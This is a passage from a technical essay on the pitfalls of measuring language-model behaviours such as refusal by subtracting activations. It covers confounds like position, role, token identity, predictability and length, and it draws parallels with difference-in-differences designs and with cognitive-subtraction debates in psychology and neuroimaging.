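This is a concern for within-prompt differences because the baseline they subtract may contain the most useful part of the signal, although Ye and colleagues did not test such a difference. Averaging the baseline over the whole prompt would reduce the problem, but the prompt average in the table still steered better than the answer average. Both results are for behaviours that the prompt asks for, where we should expect a large $k$.

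Ye and colleagues propose a different baseline, which they call tail subtraction. The full prompt has an instruction, three examples, a final question and the beginning of an answer. The "tail" has only the question and the beginning of the answer. They subtract the last-token activation of the tail from that of the full prompt. For vectors built by averaging, success rose as follows:

| Model | No subtraction | Subtracting ordinary negative examples | Subtracting the tail |
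|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

This works like a very closely matched between-prompt difference. The two activations come from the same words at the same point in the exchange, and nothing in the tail calls for the behaviour. But the instruction remains a confound, as in the lie-detection datasets that von Klinski and colleagues criticised.

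### Stored in the context or added at the end?

A signal at the boundary token may have been present much earlier in the context, or the model may have assembled it only at that token. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to distinguish these cases. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B-it a text description of a two-branch graph and had it choose action A or B. Sion wanted to know whether the model's activations just before the choice represented what lay on the branch it did *not* choose.

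The first two attempts show how easily a probe can mislead. The first probe identified the right state in both graphs of a related pair only 2.0% of the time, while a classifier using simple features of the text and the model's choice did so 19.5% of the time. The second, improved probe reached about 69%, but only two states were possible at that depth, and a control that predicted the chosen state and then picked the other one reached 82%.

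For the third attempt, Sion built pairs of graphs in which the chosen branch stayed the same and two states on the other branch, C and D, swapped roles. In one graph C led to a reward and D to a dead end, and in the other it was the reverse. The probe combined the activations at the boundary token and at the tokens that named C and D.

If the rules that differ come after the names, causal masking guarantees that the activations at the names are identical in both graphs, and Sion checked that they matched bit for bit. Only the boundary activation can then show which state leads on. With the rules in this position, the probe was right in 52.1% of graphs, which is indistinguishable from guessing (p = 0.18). When the rules came first, it was right in 70.3%.

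The probe passed two checks of its sensitivity, including finding the first state on the chosen branch among twelve candidates in 88.6% of cases. The late result is therefore informative about this probe, but it doesn't show that the model lacks such a representation. A decoder that used only the activations at the names scored 44.5%, so the early result depended on the combination and not on stored information alone. The two conditions also used different sets of graphs.

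Sion's original statistical test would have been badly wrong. It counted a pair as a success if the probe was right about both graphs, and compared the success rate with 25%, the chance of guessing two coin flips. But the correct answer always differs between the two graphs, so the rate depends on how a probe's guesses are related:

| A probe with no information that | Graphs correct | Pairs with both correct |
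|---|---|---|
| guesses independently each time | 50% | 25% |
| always gives the same answer for both | 50% | 0% |
| always gives opposite answers | 50% | 50% |

In simulations of the last kind, the test gave a positive result every time. Sion noticed this before collecting the activations and changed the score to the share of individual graphs that were correct, using a randomisation test over families of related graphs. In 5,000 simulated datasets with no real effect, the new test had a false positive rate of 2.5% for independent guesses and 2.2% for opposite ones, against an intended 2.5%. The same mistake can occur with matched pairs of behaviour and comparison prompts if a pair counts as correct only when both members are right.

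### Would an earlier baseline help?

Taking the baseline from an earlier part of the prompt reduces anticipation, but it also removes less of the confound. Suppose the baseline contains a share $a$ of the content gap $G$ and a share $k$ of the behaviour, and ignore any bias from incomplete carry-over. The difference-in-differences is then

$$(1-k)\,\bar b_B + (1-a)\,G$$

With a true behaviour component of 5 and a content gap of 2, some invented shares give:

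| Baseline taken from | $a$ | $k$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared opening, before the request | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| The first half of the request | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| The whole request | 1 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| The template tokens after the request | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The first row is exact when both groups of prompts begin with the same text. Causal masking makes their activations identical up to the first token that differs, so the baseline can contain neither anticipation nor any of the confound. Subtracting it therefore gives the ordinary between-prompt difference.

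For refusal, the third row is probably the best compromise, because Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal dominates only after the request has ended. The encoding baseline suits multi-step calculation even better, because the prompt contains the problem but not most of the results. It is a poor choice for response length, answers the model can recall and one-word judgements, where the boundary token may hold nearly all the relevant information.

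When a behaviour follows from an explicit instruction, as in most experiments on deception, every prompt token after the instruction may reflect it. If the instruction comes at the end of the prompt, it cannot affect a baseline taken from the earlier tokens. But an experimenter who can put the instruction there can also give both groups the same text before it, which makes the two baselines identical and subtracting them unnecessary.

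## Which confounds change between prompt and response?

A baseline that contains none of the behaviour can still leave confounds, because response tokens differ from prompt tokens in many other ways. They come later, they belong to a different speaker, and the model assigns much higher probability to its own words than to a user's. A comparison group cancels these changes only if they are equally large in both groups. Careful matching can make the changes in position and speaker roughly equal, but the changes in wording, predictability and length usually remain unequal because the behaviour partly determines them. Refusals, for example, tend to be shorter and more formulaic than answers.

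### Position and the first token

Anything that varies with position will appear in a within-prompt difference. Suppose the reading along some direction rises by $\beta$ per position, whatever the text. The average position is $(n+1)/2$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens and $n+(m+1)/2$ in a response of $m$ tokens, so the within-prompt difference contains

$$\beta\left(n+\frac{m+1}{2}\right)-\beta\,\frac{n+1}{2}=\beta\,\frac{n+m}{2}$$

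If every prompt has 100 tokens, a 40-token refusal contributes $70\beta$ and a 400-token answer contributes $250\beta$. Subtracting the comparison group's difference therefore removes $180\beta$ too much. Real positional effects are less regular than this, and Song and Zhong found much smaller ones in Llama 2 than in GPT-2. Based on their decomposition, a researcher could correct for position by averaging the activations at position $t$ over many texts, subtracting the overall mean, and removing the result from every activation at that position.

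The first token needs separate treatment because its activation is often enormous. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi measured an activation length of 941 at the first token of the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, and about 45 at other tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces such activations to a few blocks that write extreme values into certain dimensions. The residual stream carries these values through most of the network, until one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding the opposite values. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), these activations serve as a default target for attention and probably matter for predictions at other positions.

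The first token of the sequence is always in the prompt, so its large activation enters the baseline and nothing in the response offsets it. In Phi-2, it would add a vector of length 941/20 ≈ 47 to the average over a 20-token prompt, which is as long as an ordinary activation, but only 9.4 over a 100-token prompt. Chat prompts usually start with the same special token, which has the same activation in every prompt, so subtracting a comparison group cancels it when prompt lengths match. If the harmful prompts had 20 tokens and the harmless ones 100, a vector of length about 38 would remain.

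Leaving the first token out of the average removes this confound. How much the confound matters depends on the architecture. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a largest single value of 17,536 in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters, compared with 378 in a version with gated attention, which can scale down what attention adds to the residual stream.

### User and assistant

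In a chat, the user writes the prompt and the assistant writes the response. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, isolated the effect of this by placing the same text in an assistant, user or system message. They describe the activation at each layer and token as

$$h^{(r)} \approx c + \mathbf{1}[r = A]\,u + \varepsilon^{(r)}$$

where $c$ is the content, $r$ is the role, and $u$ is an offset that the model adds only when the message is the assistant's. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the assistant version stood apart from the other two in this way. In Qwen3.8-27B it did so at all 64 layers and in each of 75 test texts.

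A within-prompt difference contains all of $u$, and averaging over a longer response does not necessarily dilute it. Li and colleagues compared the first and last thirds of a message in Qwen3.8-27B and found that the offset kept 99% of its size, while the difference between the user and system versions kept only 50%.

Every prompt comes from a user and every response from the assistant, so the difference between them includes an offset from the change of role. A comparison group removes this offset if it is the same for refusals and answers, but it may differ slightly. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of role follows writing style as well as the role tag. A stock refusal is closer to typical assistant prose than a poem or a block of code is, so refusals may have a larger offset than many answers.

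### The current token and the next one

An activation starts out as the vector for the current token, and that token still influences it in later layers. In the small transformers that Yan and colleagues studied, the hidden rule and the current token together explained most of the variation in activations late in a sequence.

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, measured how much the token affects the router's choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model that wrote 851 sorting programs from one prompt. They compared pairs of programs, scoring the overlap as the number of experts chosen in both divided by the number chosen in either. For programs that compiled to identical assembly code, overlap averaged 0.65 where the tokens were the same and 0.18 where they differed. Random choice would give 0.016. The token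 mattered most in the first layer (0.83 against 0.09) and less in the middle layers (0.62 against 0.22 at layer 14), so a middle layer is a better place to look for a behaviour than an early one.

Refusals and answers use different words from the start. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B's responses to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The large majority of refusals began with "I", but almost no compliant answers did. Those most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%). In *SDialog* (2025), refusals also usually began with "I", while the most likely first word of responses to harmless requests, "Here", had an average probability of only 0.26. Subtracting the comparison group therefore adds this difference in vocabulary to the estimate.

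The token the model is about to write can also be a confound. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a steering direction from questions about social norms with answers labelled A, B and C, and then reassigned the letters. The direction pushed the model more strongly towards the original letter than towards the answer it had labelled. A component with only 15.4% of the direction's squared length kept 96.3% of the effect. Similarly, a direction built from refusals could largely be a direction for writing "I".

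### Predictability

Models usually write words they consider likely, whereas users write whatever they want. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. The entropy is zero when one token has probability 1, and 0.69 nats when two tokens each have probability 0.5. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found a median entropy of 0.02 nats for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats on web pages without chat formatting.

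Comparing chat with web text changes the author, subject and format at once. To separate these, Asvin G. and Lindsey had a model process its own responses and those of four other models to the same 20 prompts, formatted as assistant messages, user messages or plain text. The model's own text and the assistant format each lowered entropy. In models with about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text than on other models' text, but this effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion. Most of the gap between chat and web text therefore probably comes from the kind of text and the format.

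These differences appear in the model's activations as well as its output. Llama's activations represent how surprising the latest token was, and pushing them towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction. The activations also encode entropy, but the direction for the model's own text is nearly perpendicular to the direction for another model's text in the same format. So even if a prompt and a response had the same entropy, subtracting the activations of one from those of the other might not cancel the entropy signal.

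A comparison group removes only the change in predictability that both groups share. Suppose entropy averages 2.0 nats in all the prompts, 0.1 in refusals and 0.5 in answers, and that a reading rises by 2 for every nat that entropy falls. From prompt to response, the reading rises by 3.8 when the model refuses and by 3.0 when it answers, so the difference-in-differences is 0.8, even though the reading depends on entropy and not on refusal itself.

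### Length and style

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides a refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the particular request. The statement is short and highly predictable, but the rationale may be neither. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 16 models responded to 200 harmful requests and found that the refusals were generally explicit and often came with a safer alternative. People checked 77 of the refusals by hand and found no hedges. If a model writes a page about safer alternatives, its refusal is long and resembles an ordinary answer for most of its length.

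Length affects an average even when position has no effect. If a refusal signal has strength 10 at five tokens and is absent elsewhere, the average is 2.5 over a 20-token response and 0.25 over a 200-token one. Reading every response at the same token number is also risky. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that fixed positions often landed on padding or the end-of-text token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares only the first 50 tokens, which equalises length but gives more weight to the opening words, where refusals are most formulaic.

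Whether all this violates parallel trends depends on what we want to estimate. If we want the total effect of refusing, the shorter and more predictable text is part of that effect. But the design is meant to isolate the computation behind the refusal, so we need to know how the activations would have changed in a response that was equally short, formulaic and predictable but did not refuse. The ordinary answers in the comparison group don't show this, so parallel trends fails.

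A model can learn to refuse without stock wording such as "I'm sorry". Kim and Kim trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B on refusals that combined stock wording with a rationale, and another on rationales alone. Both complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one test set. In a second set, the first complied with 2% and the second with 6%. A component that responds only to "I'm sorry" would miss most of the second model's refusals, even though that model refuses nearly as reliably as the first.

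### Feedback from the text already written

An average of activations over a refusal includes the model's reactions to the words it has already written. Suppose a refusal signal of 3 at the boundary token leads the model to write "I", and each of the next 20 tokens has a signal of 6 because the model is now processing a refusal in progress. The response average is 6 and excludes the signal that started the refusal. The later activations also help to continue the refusal, but an average can't separate that role from the reaction to earlier words.

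In 20 pairs of programs that Hayashi and colleagues collected, the two programs shared all their text up to one point and then continued with different tokens. Shortly after the split, the expert overlap at positions with the same token was 0.58. After 200 more tokens it was 0.29, so the model was processing the same token less similarly in the two programs. This decline is the accumulated effect of the many earlier tokens that differed by then.

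A model's predictions after its opening words also depend on how likely it was to produce those words itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama continue from the words "Haggis is", once after a request to describe haggis and once after a request to think of any food. Its predictions over the next few hundred tokens were less certain in the second case, and the same was true of all eight topics they tried. The difference went the other way in the model without chat training, which suggests that the open-endedness of the second request does not explain the result alone.

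The comparison could be limited to tokens before a refusal and an answer diverge, but this usually leaves only activations from the prompt, because the responses diverge at their first token. Two responses to the same prompt have identical activations up to that point, so the difference between them is zero. Comparing these earlier activations across different prompts can show what inclines the model to refuse, but not what it computes while refusing.

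### Controlling for the response text

Another possible remedy is to compare refusals with answers of the same length or predictability. Economists call variables like these "bad controls". In *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026), Caetano, Callaway and colleagues define a bad control as a variable that the treatment changes and that also affects how the outcome would have changed without the treatment. Their example is the effect of losing a job on earnings. Comparing people in similar occupations makes parallel trends more plausible, but losing a job can also push people into worse occupations.

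Including a bad control as observed biases the estimate, while dropping it amounts to assuming that it never mattered. Caetano and colleagues instead estimate what the control would have been without the treatment. In their application, the estimated effect of job loss was about 30% smaller than with either of the usual approaches. For a refusal, the equivalent would be to estimate the length and wording of the answer the model would have given if it had not refused.

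Controlling for the observed text can reverse the sign of an effect. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give the example of a civics class that raises voter turnout by making students more interested in politics. Suppose researchers compare only the students who have little interest afterwards. The students who took the class and still have little interest come disproportionately from poorer families. The untreated group is more mixed and might vote more often, which would make the class appear to reduce turnout.

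Matching responses by length creates a similar imbalance. A model can refuse almost any request in 20 tokens but can answer only simple questions that briefly. The matched groups would then differ in prompt difficulty even if the original groups did not.

If we could hold the entire text constant, we would instead be asking whether the model's state differs between two cases in which it writes the same words. This comparison would exclude any part of the refusal computation that always shows up in the wording.

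### The same token from different states

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, held a single token constant instead. They sampled 64 responses to each problem from mixture-of-experts models and recorded which experts were active while the model was predicting that token. The record therefore reflects only the text before the token, not the token itself.

One comparison used the marker that ends a Qwen model's response, across ten mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the nearest neighbours, judged by similarity of expert use, came from a different problem. A second comparison used the marker that opens gpt-oss's final answer, across low, medium and high reasoning effort. Fewer than 1% of the neighbours came from a different effort level.

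The model's internal state can therefore differ even when the token is the same, so a comparison at a shared word can still detect differences in what the model is doing. But the preceding text also differed, and the effort setting appears in the prompt, so these differences could reflect topic, instructions or the reasoning already written. The results also concern the choice of experts, not the residual stream directly.

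Chen and colleagues also give some idea of how much the text contributes. They compared expert use across the 64 responses and picked the one that most resembled its neighbours. On mathematics and science questions, a random pick was correct 66.3% of the time. Comparing expert use only at the marker that introduces the answer raised this to 71.1%, and a 16-token window that extends into the answer raised it to 73.9%. Nearly two thirds of the gain was therefore available before the model wrote any of the answer. The rest may come from the answer's opening words or from averaging over more tokens.

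### Three rules for a matched contrast

Tuomi's method in *Contrastive Projection*, which translates the difference between two prompts into vocabulary, goes further than fixing one token. Tuomi gives three rules for choosing the prompts and shows in Phi-2 what happens when a pair breaks them:

| Rule | Effect of breaking it |
|---|---|
| Start both prompts with the same few words | Changing "The" to "the" at the start of one prompt lowered the difference vector's cosine similarity to a well-matched reference from 0.85 to 0.64 |
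| Compare them at the same current token | Ending one prompt in "boring" and the other in "dull" raised the length of the difference at layer 1 from 3–5 to 30, and word endings such as "ly" and "ers" hid the intended contrast until the last few layers |
| Choose a point where both predict the same next token | After "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is", the difference gives the predicted answers, such as "Tokyo" and "yen". One word earlier, where both prompts predict "is", it gives words about places and money |

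Even a well-matched pair can differ in more than one way. Between "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", Tuomi found differences in edibility, in resemblance to a pet and in temperature, with projections of 21, −20 and 15 at layer 20. Tuomi then moved the cold-dog activation towards the hot-dog one along each direction and measured the share of food words among the food and animal words predicted next:

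| Directions changed | Share of food words |
|---|---|
| Edibility | 0.03 |
| Resemblance to a pet | 0.01 |
| Temperature | 0.00 |
| Edibility and resemblance to a pet | 0.98 |
| The whole difference | 1.00 |

Temperature was a large part of the difference but had no effect on the prediction. The other two directions together produced nearly all of the effect, but each had almost none alone, so testing each component separately would have missed the cause.

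Averaging over several comparison prompts can remove incidental differences like temperature. Tuomi compared "hot dog" with cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs. At the word "dog", averaging moved the highest-ranked food word from rank 17 to rank 3 in Pythia-1.4B and from 60 to 20 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A trained probe separated the food sense from the animal sense almost perfectly in both models, so the distinction was present even where no food word ranked highly. The top-ranked words are also unreliable as labels. In five networks that differed only in their random starting values, the top ten words overlapped by an average of 0.08, although the difference favoured the right concept every time. Tuomi chose the published examples from several hundred, so they can't be used to estimate how often the method works.

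A within-prompt difference breaks the second and third rules because it subtracts an average over some words from an average over others. It also breaks the first rule unless the researcher leaves out the start of the prompt. A difference-in-differences removes these mismatches only if they are the same in both groups, which is unlikely given how refusals are worded.

For refusal, the template tokens between the user's request and the response may be the best place to satisfy all three rules. They are the same in every chat and come well after the start. If the model has learned the template, it should predict the same next token for both prompts at every template token except the last. The third rule fails at that last token, the boundary token, because one prompt leads to "I" and the other to "The". *Contrastive Projection* did not test refusals, and topic would remain a confound at these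 tokens. But a refusal signal there could not come from the words of the refusal, because the model has not written any yet.

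## Does a new behaviour leave the rest of the computation unchanged?

A new behaviour usually changes the rest of the computation. When a model starts to refuse, for example, it stops working on the answer. Suppose that work on an answer adds 3 to some reading during the response, and that a refusing model drops this work but adds 5 through its refusal computation. The difference-in-differences is then 2, even if parallel trends and no anticipation both hold. This is the correct effect of refusing on the reading, but it is smaller than the 5 that the refusal computation itself contributes.

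We can interpret the difference as the new computation alone only if we also assume that everything else the model does stays the same. Psychologists, who encountered this assumption long before researchers began subtracting activations, call it pure insertion.

### Timing a thought by subtraction

In 1868, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders proposed measuring how long a mental process takes by subtracting reaction times. Suppose people need 220 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, and 300 milliseconds when they must press the left button for red and the right one for green. The difference of 80 milliseconds is the estimated time for telling the colours apart and choosing a button.

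Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, breaks the subtraction method into three hypotheses: the easier task uses process A, the harder task uses A and B with A taking exactly as long as before (pure insertion), and the two durations add up. If the harder task takes 80 milliseconds longer on average, the method attributes all 80 to B. But if 30 of those milliseconds come from people looking at the light for longer, B takes only 50, and the error can't be detected from the two averages.

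Four tasks make a test possible. Let $RT_0$ be the reaction time in a basic task, $RT_1$ the time with process B added, $RT_2$ the time with process C added instead, and $RT_3$ the time with both. If insertion is pure, B takes equally long with and without C:

$$RT_3 - RT_2 = RT_1 - RT_0$$

This works only if the tasks include B without C and C without B. Sternberg criticises a proposed test for brain scans that used a series of ever more complex tasks. With $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_3$ as the brain activity in three such tasks, it checked whether

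$$A_3 - A_0 = (A_1 - A_0) + (A_3 - A_1)$$

The $A_1$ terms cancel, so this is true of any three numbers. The same mistake would be easy to make with activations, because the change from the prompt to the second half of a response always equals the change from the prompt to the first half plus the change from the first half to the second.

Sternberg's alternative, the additive-factor method of *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), keeps the task the same and varies the conditions, such as the legibility of a stimulus. If the effects of two factors on reaction time add, the factors probably act on separate stages of processing.

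Research on sleep deprivation shows how the choice of method can change the conclusion. Researchers who compared performance across many tasks concluded that sleepiness impairs all cognitive functioning. But in experiments that varied several factors within one task, sleepiness seemed to affect how people identified a stimulus and not how they chose a response. Sternberg suggests that every task may have a perceptual component, in which case a purely perceptual impairment would show up in all of them.

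### Subtracting brain scans

Early brain imaging researchers adopted Donders' method. They scanned people during two tasks, one of which involved an extra process, and attributed the difference in brain activity to that process. Friston and Price (2011), in *Modules and brain mapping*, look back on this as "our first misconception".

Friston and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, had argued that pure insertion is not valid for the brain because cognitive processes interact. Their remedy was a factorial design, which includes every combination of the processes and measures how much the effect of one depends on the other. They applied it to the naming of objects. Retrieving the sound of a name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, but it strongly changed how that region responded to objects. Some invented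 activity levels show the pattern:

| | No name retrieved | Name retrieved | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No object to recognise | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Object to recognise | 14 | 19 | 5 |

A researcher who ran the study without objects would conclude that the region has nothing to do with names. A researcher who used only objects would find an effect of 5 but could not tell that it depends on the object. With all four conditions, a researcher can compute the interaction, (19 − 14) − (10 − 10) = 5.

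The choice of baseline can also distort the result. Many imaging studies subtracted activity during rest, assuming that a resting brain was inactive. Stark and Squire (2001), in *When Zero Is Not Zero*, found that the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, was more active during rest than during several simple tasks. With rest as the baseline, its activity during memory tasks looked weaker, disappeared or changed sign.

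The model is also active during the encoding phase, so subtracting that phase removes any component that the model uses equally in both phases, even if the response depends on it.

### What the next layer receives

Transformers have one advantage over brains here. Sternberg notes that imaging researchers seldom test whether activity from different processes adds up, whereas the residual stream is a sum by construction. But a layer does not receive that sum directly. In the common design that *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes, the attention or MLP part of a layer, written here as $F$, first normalises its input:

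$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

The usual normalisation method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies fixed weights. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Both make the strength of each signal depend on the size of all the others.

A new behaviour can weaken an existing signal after normalisation without changing it in the residual stream. For example, if a behaviour adds 12 in the third dimension of the activation $(3, 4, 0)$, the activation becomes $(3, 4, 12)$ and its length grows from 5 to 13. The first component is still 3, but it falls from 0.6 of the length to 3/13, or about 0.23. After normalisation, the next layer receives this signal at about 38% of its former strength, so a later component that responds only when the signal exceeds some threshold may stop responding. The subtraction gives $(0, 0, 12)$, which accurately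 describes the change in the residual stream but doesn't show this weakening.

The opposite error is also possible. If the first component grew from 3 to about 9.5, it would keep its share of 0.6. The subtraction would then show an increase of 6.5, even though the signal reaches the next layer exactly as strongly as before.

*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the general formula for video generators, in which a single dimension can be extremely large. If that dimension has size $A$ and the squares of the others sum to $E$, normalisation shrinks the others by a factor of about

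$$\left(1 + \frac{A^2}{E}\right)^{-1/2}$$

With $A = 12$ and $E = 25$, this is 5/13, as in the example.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small, meaning what its output contributes to the score of the correct next token without passing through later layers. A common shortcut computes this effect as if removing the head would leave the normalisation unchanged. The shortcut's error averaged 49% of the size of the true effect. They then replaced the normalisation with a fixed scale, one layer at a time, while fine-tuning the model. The error fell to zero, and the model predicted text almost as well as a version with the same amount of fine-tuning and its normalisation intact (a loss of 3.08 against 3.01).

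Removing a component also changes what the others do. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of single attention heads with their output on unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. They found this self-repair in many heads and several model families. Possibly 30% of it came from normalisation alone, because the residual stream vector usually gets shorter without the head and the model then divides it by a smaller number. Some later layers also changed their output. The amount of compensation varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so a single constant could not correct for it.

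### A persona and a task

Many prompts ask a model to play a role while doing something, such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book". Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether the effects of the persona and the task simply add. Each test used four prompts:

| | Baseline task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline persona | A thoughtful person gives advice on a difficult decision | A thoughtful person writes a haiku about Monday mornings |
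| New persona | Yoda gives advice on a difficult decision | Yoda writes a haiku about Monday mornings |

Let $h_{BB}$, $h_{XB}$, $h_{BY}$ and $h_{XY}$ be the activations for the baseline prompt, the new persona alone, the new task alone and both together. The effects relative to the baseline are

$$\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB} \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB} \qquad \Delta_{XY} = h_{XY} - h_{BB}$$

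and the interaction is whatever the separate effects leave unexplained:

$$\mathrm{Inter} = \Delta_{XY} - \Delta_X - \Delta_Y$$

Xu ran the model on the combined prompt, replaced the activation at one layer and position with the additive prediction $h_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$, and measured how much the predictions for ten tokens changed. The measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. At response positions, all four prompts had the same forced response, which the model had written for the combined prompt. These are the medians for Gemma 2 2B over 12 combinations of persona and task:

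| Position | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary token | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 |
| First response token | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| Second response token | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.060 |

Xu treats values below 0.1 as essentially unchanged. By that standard, the additive prediction works at all three positions up to layer 10 and at the two response tokens up to layer 14. At the boundary token it gets worse quickly, with a value of 1.371 at layer 18. Two small Qwen models showed a similar pattern, as did a larger set of 48 combinations with longer personas.

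The early layers are a weak test, though, because the four prompts may produce nearly the same activation there, in which case almost any combination of them will be a good substitute. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, compared activations at the last prompt token when the same text came with two different instructions. The normalised squared distance between them was 0.0001 to 0.01 in early layers and 0.1 to 1 in the last ones.

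Xu's check on behaviour raises a similar doubt. For each of eight personas, Xu listed characteristic expressions in advance, such as "single point of failure" for an engineer. The model then wrote 80 tokens for each of 24 combinations, with the change made at the boundary token in layer 14:

| Condition | Responses with at least one expression |
|---|---|
| Persona in the prompt, activation unchanged | 16 of 24 |
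| Persona in the prompt, additive prediction substituted | 14 of 24 |
| Persona in the prompt, persona effect $\Delta_X$ subtracted | 15 of 24 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

The additive prediction preserved most of the persona's vocabulary, but so did subtracting the persona effect. This check therefore can't show that the prediction got the persona right. Xu's explanation is that response tokens attend to the persona's description in the prompt, so a change at one position makes little difference.

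A further experiment supports this. Xu replaced the persona's description with "a thoughtful person" and tried to restore the persona by changing the boundary activation at layer 14. With no substitution, the median divergence from the response with the full persona was 3.05. Substituting the additive prediction lowered it to 2.84. Substituting the real activation from the full prompt lowered it only to 2.64, so error in the additive prediction was not the main obstacle to restoring the persona. Substituting the additive prediction at up to nine layers gave values between 2.81 and 3.04.

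Pure insertion is therefore a fair approximation for the next few tokens, at some layers in three small models. For longer responses, Xu's results mainly show that much of the persona's influence bypasses the position Xu changed.

### The same formula with another meaning

Written out in full, Xu's interaction is

$$\mathrm{Inter} = (h_{XY} - h_{XB}) - (h_{BY} - h_{BB})$$

Xu's calculation becomes the difference-in-differences if "behaviour prompts" replaces "new persona" and "generation phase" replaces "new task". Xu tests whether persona and task combine by addition, and a large interaction counts against this. In a difference-in-differences, by contrast, the interaction is the behaviour the researcher is looking for.

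Suppose the four readings are 1 for the baseline, 3 for the persona alone, 4 for the task alone and 6 for both. The interaction is 6 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 0, so the two effects are additive. If the same numbers were instead prompt readings of 1 for the comparison group and 3 for the behaviour group, and response readings of 4 and 6 respectively, the difference-in-differences would also be zero, (6 − 4) − (3 − 1) = 0, and the researcher would conclude that the behaviour had no effect along this direction.

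Xu can test additivity because the new persona and the new task can each appear without the other. A refusal, however, occurs in only one of the four cells, the response to behaviour prompts. Estimating the refusal's effect uses all four averages, so none is left to test whether the rest of the computation stayed the same. Testing that would require another factor, such as topic, that varies among both refused and answered prompts. If refusing doesn't change how the model processes topic, changing the topic should shift the activations equally in both groups.

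Arora and colleagues found interactions between dates that the model barely used, and Xu's results show that even a large interaction can matter little. At the first response token in layer 14, the median cosine similarity between $\Delta_{XY}$ and $\Delta_X + \Delta_Y$ was 0.935. This sounds close, but two vectors at that angle differ by at least

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.935^2} \approx 0.35$$

times the length of $\Delta_{XY}$. So in a typical case the interaction was more than a third as long as the whole combined effect. Substituting the additive prediction removes this interaction, yet the median divergence was only 0.049. Xu suggests that the normalisation in the next layer may absorb part of the difference, but did not test this. Access to the persona's description through attention could also explain it.

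### More than a shift

An average difference is a single vector, so it can only describe a behaviour as the same shift for every prompt. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested how far such a shift explains the effect of an instruction. In one of their six datasets, models processed 1,920 short stories, once with a question about the topic and once with a question about the emotion. The researchers took the activation at the last prompt token and looked for one rule that would turn the "topic" activations into the "emotion" activations for all stories. They tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the one before:

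1. add the same vector to every activation
2. also rotate or reflect all activations together and scale them by one factor
3. scale each rotated axis by its own factor
4. apply any linear map, which can mix dimensions, and add a vector
5. apply a small neural network

Across three language models and three models that also process images, adding a vector explained the largest share of the change in held-out examples, especially in early layers. This supports using subtraction. But adding the same vector to every story doesn't change the distances between stories, so it can't bring the sad stories closer together. The activations came close to the grouping needed for the second question only when the rule could mix dimensions.

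Cheng and Kriegeskorte also put the transformed activations back into the model while the prompt still contained the first question. Adding a vector moved the model's answers towards those for the second question, and the more flexible rules moved them further.

The algebra shows what an average would miss. Let $h$ be the activation with the first instruction and $h' = Mh + v$ the activation with the second, where $M$ is a matrix and $v$ a vector. With $I$ as the identity matrix, the change is

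$$h' - h = v + (M - I)\,h$$

The first term is the same for every story, but the second depends on the story. If phases replace the instructions, the second term is a form of the content-by-phase interaction in the earlier four-part decomposition. Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared two instructions, not a prompt and its response, so the size of this term in a within-prompt difference is unknown.

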